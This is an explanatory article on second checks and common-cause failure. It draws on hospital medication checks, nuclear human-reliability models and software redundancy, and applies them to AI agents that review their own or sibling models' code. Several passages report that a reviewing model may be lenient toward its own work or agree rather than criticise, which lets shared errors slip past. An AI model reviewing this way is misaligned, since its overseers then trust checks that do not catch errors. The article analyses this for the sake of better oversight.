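# Independent double-checking and common-cause failure when AI agents verify their own work

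## Second checks, common causes and the probability that both checkers miss

A second check, or double check, is a further inspection of work, by a person or a model, before the work takes effect. Hospitals ask for one for medicines that do serious harm at the wrong dose. For example, a nurse who has drawn up insulin asks a colleague to confirm the drug, the amount and the patient before the injection. Software teams ask for one before merging a change into the shared code. More and more of those changes come from coding agents, which are language models that write, edit and run software with little supervision. The reviewer is often a language model too, sometimes the same one that wrote the change.

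If two checkers each overlook one error in ten, and their lapses are independent, one error in a hundred gets past both. The share that both miss can be much higher than people expect if the checkers have a source of trouble in common, for example when two nurses read the same smudged prescription or two models read the same ambiguous specification.

A checker's miss rate is the share of real errors that it fails to flag. A joint miss is an error that both checkers, or the worker and the checker, miss; some papers call it false agreement. A blind spot is a kind of error that a given checker reliably misses. With language models, it also matters which model does the checking and what is already in its context. Self-review is review of a model's output by the same model, usually in the same session. Fresh-session review uses the same model in a new session, without the conversation that produced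 the work. Cross-model review uses a different model, usually from another developer. A sibling model is one from the same developer or family as the model that did the work, or one trained on its outputs.

### Working apart and failing apart

The word "independent" has two meanings here that are easily confused. The first describes a procedure in which the checker works from the original order or specification without seeing or hearing the first worker's result or reasoning. In an independent double check, the nurse's colleague reads the prescription, works out the volume alone and only then compares results. If the nurse instead holds up the syringe and says "four units, can you sign?", that is a primed check, in which the checker already knows the first worker's conclusion.

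The other meaning of independence is statistical. Two checkers fail independently if knowing that one missed a particular error does not change the probability that the other missed it. A hospital can require the double-checking procedure, though nurses often do not follow it. Requiring the procedure does not guarantee that the checkers fail independently, so somebody has to measure whether they do.

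In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) observed that a checker who thinks an operator is reliable expects to find correct work, and so will often miss an error in plain view. Keeping the operator's answer from the checker weakens that expectation, but it does not change what the checker and the operator have in common.

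The same handbook gives the example of a man doing his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction, he will probably repeat any slip. Adding upwards the second time is better, but if he wrote a 3 that looks like an 8, he is still likely to read it as an 8. If he instead waits a day and redoes the whole return without looking at the first, he will have forgotten the sums, and Swain and Guttmann treat the arithmetic on the two days as independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably read it the same way on both days, and for errors of that sort they would assume high or even complete dependence. Whether the same separation between attempts makes their failures independent therefore depends on the kind of error.

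A different person must often be a better second checker than the same person a day later, but this is not guaranteed. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) advised analysts who use SPAR-H, a simplified method for estimating human error in nuclear plants. They warned that neither a different crew nor a long interval ensures independence, because a whole organisation can share a mindset. They also wrote that a person who makes a slip or lapse still understands the situation and is no more likely to err again, whereas a mistake comes from a wrong understanding that also spoils the next action, until new information corrects it.

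Whaley and Kelly's worked example is a reactor that lost coolant while shut down for maintenance. If the operators had disbelieved the falling level on their instruments, the pumps would eventually have begun to cavitate and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judged that the alarms would force a fresh diagnosis, so they set the dependence between the failed diagnosis and the later recovery at zero. This reasoning rests on psychological theory and engineering judgement, not on a trial of checkers, but it fits the tax return case, where a day's delay gave the man no new information about what the ambiguous instruction meant.

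### The joint-miss formula

How much shared failure costs is a matter of arithmetic. Take an error at random from the real errors that reach two checkers, and let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates. Let r be the error correlation, the degree to which the two err on the same cases more often than chance would produce, given how often each errs. Then

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula for two language models that judge the same false claims. It follows from the definition of correlation. If each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − p₁·p₂, and r is that covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives the formula. It therefore holds regardless of why the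 checkers fail, but r has to be estimated from data.

Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors, which makes the square-root term 0.09. With r = 0, 1% of errors get past both checkers. With r = 0.3, this rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. Each checker then catches only 63% of the errors the other missed, although it catches 90% of errors overall.

The 10% is a traditional starting figure and may be a realistic one. It is Swain and Guttmann's estimate of the chance that someone in a nuclear plant who routinely checks another person's work against a checklist will miss an error, with a range from 5% to 50%. They doubled it to 20% for checks without written materials and halved it for unusual one-off checks, where people pay more attention. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of industrial inspectors, who found 30% to 90% of defects,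 and from their own experience in weapons production.

The joint-miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because the better checker also misses every error that both miss. In the example this ceiling is 10%, and at that rate the second check catches nothing that the first missed. Gorbett and colleagues gave the case of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both fail on 0.5% of claims if their errors are independent and on 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible, a tenfold difference with no change in either model's accuracy. The joint-miss rate also cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1 or zero, whichever is larger, so the minimum is zero unless the two miss rates sum to more than 100%.

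In principle r can be negative. A checker who knows the worker is a novice may take extra care where the novice is weak. Swain and Guttmann mention rivalry between colleagues as another possible cause. They thought such cases were rare in power plants and left them out of their equations.

When two checkers have different miss rates, the correlation r between their misses cannot reach 1. For miss rates of 10% and 5%, its largest possible value is about 0.69, so even a correlation of 0.6 would mean that the weaker checker misses nearly all the errors that the better one misses. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report r as a fraction of its maximum.

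They also point out that a more different checker may be less accurate, and the two effects can cancel. If the colleague in the example (10% miss rate, r = 0.3) gives way to a stranger whose failures are unrelated to the first checker's but who misses 40% of errors, the pair jointly misses 4%, slightly more than before.

Two checkers who never communicate can still have correlated errors if they share even a few blind spots. Suppose that of every 100 errors there are 3 that neither checker can see, because of a flaw in the order or a gap in training that both share, and that each checker misses 7 of the other 97 at random. Each then has a miss rate of 10%. Both miss the 3 shared errors and, on average, about half of one more, so the joint miss rate is about 3.5%, which corresponds to an r of 0.28. N-version programming, in which several teams write programs separately from one specification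 and the system takes the majority answer, has the same problem.

If a reviewing model misses 37% of the bugs that a particular coding agent actually produces, that rate already reflects any weaknesses the two share, so multiplying it by the agent's bug rate gives the correct probability that a bug gets past both. A miss rate measured on bugs that an experimenter planted may be far lower, and using it in the same calculation again assumes that the agent and the reviewer fail independently.

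### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers encountered this problem in machinery long before language models reviewed code. A plant with two backup pumps should survive the loss of one, but it may lose both at once if they came from the same faulty batch or the same crew serviced them with the wrong grease. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, stress that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them and date the first guideline for modelling them to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

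Common causes also produce errors in human work. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three instruments one after another. If each calibration had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong once in a million times. But the technician first sets up test equipment used for all three, and a fault in that setup makes every calibration wrong. Swain and Guttmann estimate the chance of a faulty setup at 1%. They assume that nine times in ten the technician would become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting, and would recheck the setup. That leaves a one in a thousand chance that all three are wrong, which is a thousand times higher than if the errors were independent. Most of the protection in that estimate comes from the technician's suspicion, and Swain and Guttmann chose its probability by judgement.

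The beta-factor model accounts for common causes by splitting each component's failures into a fraction β that affects all the copies at once and a remainder that affects each copy separately. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability engineers, describes it as the most basic common-cause model and states its central assumption, that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

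With β = 0.1, one tenth of each checker's 10% miss rate, or 1% of all errors, comes from causes that defeat both checkers. The remaining 9% is independent, so the chance that both miss separately is 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%. The joint-miss rate is therefore about 1.8%, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.09. Even a correlation that most people would call negligible nearly doubles the joint-miss rate from the 1% expected of fully independent checkers. The case of the 3 invisible errors in 100 is the same model with β = 0.3.

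With β = 0.1, adding checkers of the same kind cannot bring the model's joint-miss rate below the 1% due to the common cause. A third checker lowers the rate from 1.8% to about 1.07%, and a fourth lowers it to about 1.01%. If the four checkers were independent, they would let through one error in ten thousand. The model's all-or-nothing assumption is crude, since a real shared cause may defeat only two checkers out of three. Engineers have finer models for such cases, and O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, name the alpha-factor model as one of the most widely adopted. It uses observed ratios of common-cause to independent failures.

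The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has found that a raised potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the seriousness of a plant's shortcoming. Its analysts first group components with a high potential to fail together, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. These similarities are only a reason to suspect a shared vulnerability, though, and NRC staff working on revised guidance with Idaho National Laboratory cautioned that modelling uncertainty can sometimes lead analysts to overestimate the danger.

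The same caution applies to people and models. Two reviewers from one hospital, or two models from one developer, are obvious candidates for a common-cause group, but that doesn't establish how large β is for them. The NRC keeps a database of common-cause failures for pumps and valves, whereas anyone who wants β for a pair of reviewers has to measure it.

### The dependence levels of THERP

Nuclear engineers estimated the same quantity differently for human error. Swain and Guttmann's handbook, issued as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983, set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two tasks. Each level has an equation that converts k, the probability of failing the later task on its own, into the probability of failing it after a failure on the earlier task. The table applies the equations to the two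 checkers with 10% miss rates.

| Dependence | Equation | Miss rate on errors the other checker missed | Joint-miss rate | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| Low | (1+19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1+6k)/7 | 23% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| High | (1+k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 1 |

All five are one formula with different weights. The probability of failing again is a + (1−a)k, a weighted average of certain failure and the ordinary rate k, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. For two checkers with equal miss rates, dividing the joint-miss formula by p gives r + (1−r)p, which is the same expression. So choosing a THERP level for two equally good checkers amounts to guessing their error correlation. (With unequal miss rates the two numbers come apart.)

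The analyst chooses the level of dependence largely by judgement. Swain and Guttmann tell the analyst to assume more dependence when two tasks are close in time and space or serve the same function, and when the people are alike in status, training and responsibility. If in doubt, the analyst should choose the higher level. Swain and Guttmann assumed high dependence between a worker and a partner who reads out the steps and checks them, and among several people who check the same routine task in turn. They gave no credit for more than two checkers and little or none for people who check their own work. Under these assumptions, the default probability that both checkers in the example miss is 5.5%, more than five times the probability if they were independent.

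SPAR-H adopted THERP's dependence levels, along with a rule for chains of checkers that sets the second checker's dependence to at least moderate and the third's to at least high. At those minimum levels, three checkers who would each miss 10% of errors on their own would together let through about 1.3%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Whaley and Kelly found that analysts were applying the rule where it did not belong. They limited it to cases where the checker stands beside the operator and their relationship matters, for example because the two know and trust each other and the check uses no form.

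For larger events in an accident, they wanted a compelling reason before anyone assumed dependence, whereas THERP requires the analyst to justify assuming independence between small steps. Two groups of specialists using the same five equations can therefore start from nearly opposite defaults, and the equations don't determine which is right.

The weights do not come from data either. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write that Swain and Guttmann assigned them without a documented technical basis, although the 1980 draft does record some reasoning. Swain and Guttmann first tried dividing the scale into quarters, but even low dependence then raised the joint failure rate far above the independent figure. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it produced joint failure rates too small to believe. They chose weights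 of roughly 5%, 15% and 50% because the results seemed realistic to them. They labelled these "interim values" and told readers to use real data instead wherever it existed. Analysts have applied the equations unchanged for more than four decades. The NRC has since developed another approach, based on how the failure of one action changes the context of later actions, but Yang and Park report that the field still relies on THERP's equations.

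### An attempt to measure the weights

Yang and Park presented their re-estimate in July 2026. They treated the weight a in THERP's general formula as a quantity to calculate from experiments. If the earlier action failed in w trials and both actions failed in m of those, m/w estimates the probability of failing the later action after failing the earlier one. Solving the formula for a then gives a = (m − wk)/(w(1−k)).

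Their data came from student operators raising a simulated nuclear reactor from 2% to 50% of full power. They used students because professionals hardly ever made errors on such a simple simulator. They report counts for eight pairs of actions, each with 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. The resulting weights range from 20% to 100%, so all eight exceed THERP's value for moderate dependence, and five are about 50% or higher.

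The counts are far too small to show that the old weights were too low, as the estimates suggest. One of the two 100% estimates rests on a single student, the only one of 16 who failed the earlier step, who also failed the later one. Had that student got the later step right, the estimate would have dropped from complete dependence to none. The list also included only pairs with at least one joint failure, so no pair with zero dependence could appear in it.

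The choice of k also affects the estimates. Yang and Park borrowed a general value of 0.001 from SPAR-H instead of using their own data, because every failure rate they observed might already reflect dependence on earlier steps. Yet their students failed some of these actions in as many as a third of the trials. For one such action, failure followed an earlier failure 53% of the time, which gives a weight of 53% with k at 0.001 but about 30% with k at the observed one third. The true weight may lie between the two, since dependence could have inflated the observed rate, but setting k too low can only raise the estimate.

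They also looked at what affects dependence. It was weaker when the two actions were in different areas of the display, which fits the idea that a shared view produces shared errors. It was stronger when the actions called for different kinds of thinking, the reverse of what one might expect. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs, such as a diagnosis followed by its execution, may be parts of one continuous task. They call the analysis preliminary and list the single scenario and the borrowed k among its limitations.

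This experiment also differs from a second check because the simulator pairs are successive steps by one operator, with nobody inspecting anyone else's work. A direct estimate would require giving a second checker many real errors that the first had missed, and good checkers miss few. In the running example, estimating the 37% to within ten percentage points either way would take about 90 such errors. At a 10% miss rate, that means starting with about 900 real errors.

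## Three views of what a second check is worth

Few organisations will collect 900 real errors before deciding whether to require a second check, so they decide mostly by argument. Some people think second checks disappoint because checkers hardly ever work independently, and they want to make them independent. Others accept that a checker will share some of the worker's blind spots, but think the check still removes errors and is worth adding when it takes little time or money. A third group would rather put the effort into a better first worker, a more accurate checker or a different kind of evidence. All three positions appear both in patient safety and in work on AI agents, and some organisations hold parts of more than one.

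### Making the check independent

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, made the case for independence in *Independent Double Checks* in June 2019. It accepted most of the complaints about double-checking, including that the checks take time and interrupt other work, that nurses do them in different ways, and that hospitals often add one as a quick fix after a serious error. ISMP recommended doing fewer double checks and having the two people check separately.

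In an example of an independent double check from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a pharmacist prepares a syringe of chemotherapy, and a nurse recalculates the dose from the order before comparing it with the syringe. ISMP worries about confirmation bias (the tendency to see what one expects) in a checker who already knows the first person's answer, but many practitioners don't share this concern. In a 2016 study that ISMP cited, only a quarter of practitioners regarded independence as essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

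ISMP wants hospitals to decide which mistake a double check should catch before requiring one, rather than require one for every high-risk medicine or every child. A bedside barcode scanner catches the wrong drug or the wrong patient more reliably than a colleague does, but a colleague may be the best safeguard against a wrongly programmed infusion pump. ISMP also describes a hypothetical cancer unit where the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate a patient's body surface area, but nobody confirms that the chemotherapy is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Checking the day would do more good than calculating the area again.

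ISMP estimates the benefit of a second check by multiplying the error rate by the share of errors the check misses. Independent double checks have detected up to 95% of errors in studies, so a check could cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. This calculation is right if the 95% comes from errors that workers actually made, as in one study of pharmacy dispensing, but another of ISMP's 95% figures comes from errors that researchers planted. ISMP's table of studies also includes a detection rate of 15%, which would cut the 10% error rate only to 8.5%. That rate was for wrong-patient errors when the checklist did not prompt nurses to verify the patient's identity.

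Like Swain and Guttmann with their ambiguous tax form, ISMP accepts that working apart does not help with every error. It expects an independent check to catch endogenous errors, which arise within one person, such as a slip in a calculation. Exogenous errors, which come from surroundings such as a badly designed label, often get past the second person too. This is one reason ISMP tells hospitals not to rely on double checks alone.

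In August 2019 Koyama, Westbrook and three colleagues published a systematic review of 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors or harm more than single-checking. ISMP replied in September with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. Its main objection was that most of the studies had not tested the kind of double-checking ISMP recommends. Six of the 13 measured only whether nurses did the checks. Only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed, and none compared error rates between the two. More than half covered all types of medicine, and only two looked at double checks reserved for a few high-risk drugs.

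ISMP added that the other seven studies, which did compare error rates, all found fewer errors with a double check. Two of the seven were of good quality, and both described their checks as independent. These results give some support to double-checking, though ISMP noted that many of the studies were too small to give meaningful results.

The reviewers had also argued that few medication errors hurt anyone, so even a large cut in errors might prevent little harm. ISMP saw this as a reason to reserve the checks for drugs where errors do hurt people.

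ISMP Canada's *Independent Double Checks* (2019), published in the same month as the review, made a related complaint. Incident reports suggested that practitioners did not understand how an independent double check differs from an ordinary one. When a member asked about moving away from double checks for high-risk medicines, ECRI (2021), a safety organisation affiliated with ISMP, repeated ISMP's position.

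*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) proposes that a language model review work in a fresh session, where it sees only the finished work, without the original instructions or any indication of who wrote it. Song attributes the weakness of self-review to the conversation that produced the work. Earlier answers anchor later judgements, and models trained on human ratings tend to agree rather than criticise. The conversation may also have grown past 50,000 tokens (fragments of words), a length at which models lose track of details, while the finished work has about 5,000. Song uses the fresh session in place of the different person who is brought in for code review and scientific peer review because authors are biased towards their own work.

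Swain and Guttmann's taxpayer needed a day to forget his sums before checking them. A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so it can check its work in a new session without delay. Song attributes any benefit to the removal of information, not to rest. But the new session runs the same model, so any gaps in its training remain.

Song's reviewer also sees less than ISMP's nurse, who has the original order. If a user asked for invoices sorted by due date and the program sorts them without error by amount, a reviewer without the request has nothing to compare the program with. Song withholds the request because a reader who knows what the author intended finds it easier to excuse what the author wrote.

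Context can help a reviewer find errors as well as lead it to excuse them. OpenAI gives the example of a change that renames one field in a service's responses. The change looks like routine cleanup but can break programs that still rely on the old name, and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines will probably approve it. A closer equivalent of ISMP's procedure would give the reviewing model the request and the surrounding code, and withhold only the first model's reasoning and conclusions.

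### Buying a cheap check that is not independent

In the running example with an error correlation of 0.3, the second checker still catches 63% of the errors that the first one missed. It catches 45% at the high level of dependence that Swain and Guttmann assumed for a partner who reads out the steps. Both figures are lower than the 90% someone might have expected, but whether the check is worthwhile depends on the resources it takes and the harm an error would do.

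Hatton (1997), in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, applied this reasoning to software. Experiments had shown that separately written programs fail together more often than chance would produce, which raised the question of whether to put all the money into one excellent program instead. Boeing chose one good version for the 777, while Airbus at least partly chose several. Hatton argued that the buyer should compare three ordinary programs that decide by majority vote, shared faults included, with the best single program that the same effort could produce. The three may still fail less often. He concluded that this was so even against the state of the art, and that several versions made most sense where failure is costly.

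The beta-factor model can be used to estimate how much three programs improve on one. Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs, and a tenth of those failures come from causes that affect all three. The majority is then wrong on 0.1% of inputs because of the shared causes and on about 0.02% because two programs happen to fail separately. The total is roughly 0.12%, an eightfold improvement on one program, compared with 34-fold if failures were fully independent. The three programs are still the better purchase unless the same money could make a single program eight times as reliable.

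Hatton also thought that the advantage would grow as reliability targets rose. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) disputed this in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. If β stays at one tenth, better programs gain slightly more from the vote, up to a limit of tenfold. But better engineering may remove mostly the separate failures. If each program's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2% while the shared 0.1% remains, β rises to one half and the vote is only twice as good as one program. Littlewood and colleagues found one earlier experiment whose data fitted Hatton's trend and another whose data showed the opposite, though they accepted that the experiments were not designed to answer this question. They concluded that the trend for a given project is very difficult to predict, so nobody should assume that several versions are always the better choice.

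Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls the case for using several versions of a program a gambling argument. If you had to bet your life on software, you would choose three programs over one, even if the three could share a fault. Bishop also describes a setup closer to a second check, in which two programs run side by side and any disagreement triggers a safe shutdown. The pair is dangerous only if both programs are faulty. If each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, independently of the others, the pair has a 99% chance of being safe, compared with 97% for a majority vote of three. A review before a merge resembles the pair, since an objection usually just delays the change.

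Teams that have an AI review every change before it is merged also consider the effort involved. At OpenAI, a model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to the shared code). In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the same underlying model writes and reviews the company's code. They argue that agents already produce more code than people can read thoroughly. They also argue that checking a change can take far less effort than writing it, because the reviewer only has to find one way it fails, while the writer has to search widely for a change that works.

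They also weigh the cost of each warning. A possible bug is worth reporting if

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of human verification + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a bug would cost $500, an engineer spends $20 of time on each warning, and a false alarm does another $30 of damage, the reviewer should report anything with more than about a 9% chance of being a real bug. OpenAI's team chose to let its reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers bypass a tool that raises too many.

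Trębacz and colleagues recognize that a model might be too lenient when reviewing its own code. To check for this indirectly, they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead authors to change the code. The rate is 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% for code written by people. This comparison can't detect errors that both the coding agent and the reviewer miss, because those errors produce no comment.

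Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. The share receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced automatic review by a team of agents. A reviewer with correlated errors can still be much better than a skim. The average review costs $15 to $25, so at $20 it would pay for itself if one review in 50 prevented a bug costing more than $1,000. Brad Carter of Datadog, a software company that uses OpenAI's reviewer, likewise told OpenAI that preventing incidents was a far more compelling reason to use it than saving time.

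Anthropic leaves the final approval to a person, but people may end up spending little time on that review. Osmani, Lunt and Wang write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) that the team behind Anthropic's coding agent now aims for the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or reverts (changes that engineers undo after merging). Claude writes roughly 90% of that team's code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Incidents and reverts are sensible measures, but they count only the errors that someone has found.

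In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.

In patient safety, the best support for this position may be ISMP's own count of seven favourable studies. Five of them did not establish that the checks were independent, so if double-checking did reduce errors in those studies, primed checks may account for some of the reduction. Ambulance crews have a practical reason to agree, since they usually work in pairs and a second look takes little extra effort. Romeo (2026), in *Create barriers between patients and medical errors*, credits a medication cross-check with helping an ambulance district in St. Charles County to reduce dosing errors, although errors can fall after a new rule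 for other reasons.

A second check is worth less if the worker takes less care because somebody else will look. A check that catches 45% of errors has no net benefit once the worker's error rate rises from 10% to about 18%. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Spending the effort elsewhere

Johanna Westbrook, who directs a research centre on health systems and safety at Macquarie University and co-wrote the 2019 review, thinks double-checking fails because of this loss of effort. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, published in May 2026, she called on hospitals to stop making double checks mandatory. She writes that American hospitals borrowed redundancy from engineering in the 1960s, assuming that two people see more than one, and that nobody tested this on wards before it spread around the world through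 policy and professional habit. She now counts double-checking among the low-value practices that take up nurses' time without improving patients' outcomes.

Her main evidence is a set of ward studies, including her own, that found no fewer errors with double-checking as nurses actually do it. She attributes this to social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task they share with others. She doubts that requiring independent checks would solve the problem, because nurses told her team that they could not do separate checks on a busy ward, and in her group's 2026 trial such checks helped only the more experienced nurses.

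Westbrook also points out that a second check takes six to nine minutes, which nurses could spend watching for patients who are getting worse. The first nurse often has to find a colleague and interrupt their work, while a patient waits for pain relief or antibiotics. Nurses are also better trained and equipped than in the 1960s. Australian nurses now have university degrees, and barcode scanners, electronic records and better packaging prevent some of the errors that a colleague once had to catch. Westbrook would let nurses decide when to ask for a second check.

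Westbrook and ISMP disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Both want far fewer double checks, and both prefer technology where it works. But ISMP would have the hospital choose which tasks to check, after studying where errors do the most harm, while Westbrook would leave the choice to the nurse at the bedside. One weakness of Westbrook's proposal is that a nurse who has misread a label usually feels no doubt and so has no reason to ask for help. The nurse can still ask because the task is difficult or the drug is dangerous, but those criteria are much the same as ISMP's.

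Some hospital staff have developed similar doubts after trying to make checks independent. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Children's Hospital Association, 2021) describes a team that set out to remove the obstacles to independent double checks. The team found so many obstacles that it searched the nursing literature for a hospital that had succeeded, and was surprised to find inconsistent evidence that the checks improve outcomes.

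Language model researchers make a version of this argument, that a model needs feedback from outside itself. According to Song, Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback and sometimes make it worse by trying. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field the same year and found no demonstration of successful self-correction using feedback from a prompted model, except in tasks exceptionally well suited to it.

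This reasoning resembles Whaley and Kelly's point about the reactor alarms. A model that reconsiders its answer has the same training and evidence, so it may repeat the mistake, or abandon a correct answer because the question implied that something was wrong. A failed test or an error message gives it new evidence. Trębacz and colleagues would reply that finding a fault can be easier than avoiding one, so a second look may help even without new evidence. But they also let their reviewer run code and trained it specially to review, and they report that both improved it. Much of the advantage they claim may therefore come from outside evidence and a more accurate checker.

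Bishop raised the same possibility for conventional software. When several teams work from one specification, their programs may agree perfectly and still be wrong. He suggested that it might be better to protect a plant with systems that work in different ways, so that if the requirements for one are wrong, another still works. He also thought that diverse programs inspire the most confidence when each is already unlikely to contain a fault, so he considered careful quality control necessary in any case.

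Outside evidence has limits too. A barcode scanner cannot detect that the doctor prescribed the wrong drug, and a test can pass incorrect work if whoever wrote it expected the wrong result.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence could answer.

- What do second checks achieve in practice? ISMP and Westbrook agree that nurses seldom do them as intended. Studies of ordinary wards can show whether the usual check is worth its cost, but not whether a properly independent one would be.
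- Does enforced independence help people? ISMP's remedy depends on it. A fair test has to give both groups the same errors to find and then ask whether nurses could keep up the procedure on a ward.
- How far do errors coincide? Hatton's argument survives a good deal of overlap, but not a β close to one. The answer may differ between programs written by people and work done by language models, and it may change as either improves.
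- Does authorship bias a model? If a model overlooks an error because it wrote the text or can see the conversation behind it, Song's fresh session should help. If it lacks the knowledge to recognise the error, a fresh session will leave the miss rate where it was.
- What does a different model add? Another developer's model may have different blind spots. It may also have learned from much the same data, or be a worse reviewer overall.
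- What does outside evidence add? Here the useful comparison is between a test, a proof or a scanner and one more reviewer at the same cost, on errors that workers really make.

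## What double-checking does on hospital wards

Hospitals have required double checks for decades, but few researchers have counted errors with and without them. Kruse and three colleagues reported an early trial in 1992, from a geriatric unit in New South Wales. On one ward, two nurses gave each medicine for 23 weeks, then one nurse did so for another 23. A second ward did this in the opposite order, and a third kept two nurses throughout as a control. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) gives the error rates as 2.12 per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

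Kruse and colleagues nevertheless recommended against double-checking. *Double-checking medication administration* (Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) reports that the second nurse prevented less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and that over 95% of the recorded errors were minor. A week of timing suggested that single-checking would save 17.1 nursing hours per 1,000 medicines, or about 20 hours for each error that double-checking prevented. If the prevented errors were minor as often as the recorded ones, double-checking took roughly 400 hours or more for each non-minor error it prevented. The trial covered only oral, inhaled and topical medicines, and the figures would be different for insulin or chemotherapy.

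The error rate was 29% lower with two nurses. If the first nurse took the same care in both periods, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors, which is worse than the 55% that THERP gives for high dependence in the running example. The 71% figure is uncertain because the researchers found errors through charts and incident reports, which leave out much of what an observer on the ward would see. Error rates also fell on all three wards during the study, perhaps because the nurses knew about the study.

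### What the reviews could not conclude

Alsulami and colleagues searched six databases up to October 2010 and found 16 articles on double-checking. Only three were purely quantitative, and the geriatric trial was the only randomised study done on a working ward. Most of the others asked staff what they thought of the practice.

One of the three came from a children's hospital in Glasgow, where 130 of 195 reported medication errors occurred despite a double check and 58 occurred without one. These counts can't be converted into error rates because nobody knew how many doses were given with and without a double check. In the same hospital, reported dispensing errors fell from 9.8 a year to about 6 after the pharmacy began to have two people check every item. The numbers were small, and staff probably left many errors unreported. Alsulami and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient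 to support or refute double-checking.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, the review by Koyama and colleagues that ISMP answered, appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2020. It drew on more quantitative studies and reached a similar conclusion. The reviewers rated only three of the 13 studies as good. One of the three, a Finnish study of 1,058 doses, found that the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double check as without one (odds ratio 0.44). Another, a simulation, found no significant difference, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

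Some of the seven studies that ISMP counted as favourable are too weak to be much evidence either way. An insulin trial found errors through anonymous self-reports in the double-checking group and through chart review in the other group, so it probably missed more errors in the double-checking group. An Australian hospital that switched to single-checking recorded nine errors in 14 months. Alsulami and colleagues report that five occurred during the double-checking period and four during single-checking, but Koyama and colleagues report the reverse.

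Even the Finnish result is hard to interpret. A review by Koyama and colleagues lists the study's checks as independent, but Westbrook, who worked on the review, later wrote with other colleagues that the study had not defined double-checking.

### What observers saw in Sydney

Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney over 22 weeks in 2016. Seven observers, all trained as nurses or pharmacists, watched the checks and, without access to the patient's chart, recorded what each nurse prepared and gave. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the record with the chart. The study counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an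 error, except for doses given at the wrong time.

The observers sorted the checks into four classes. They called a check independent only if the two nurses did every visible step separately, from reading the medicine against the chart to inspecting the final preparation. A check was primed if one nurse gave the other a detail to confirm at any step, and incomplete if the nurses left out a step. The fourth class was for doses with no second check.

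Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 36 of them (1%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231. They nearly always involved a second person, as the policy required, but that person's check was rarely independent.

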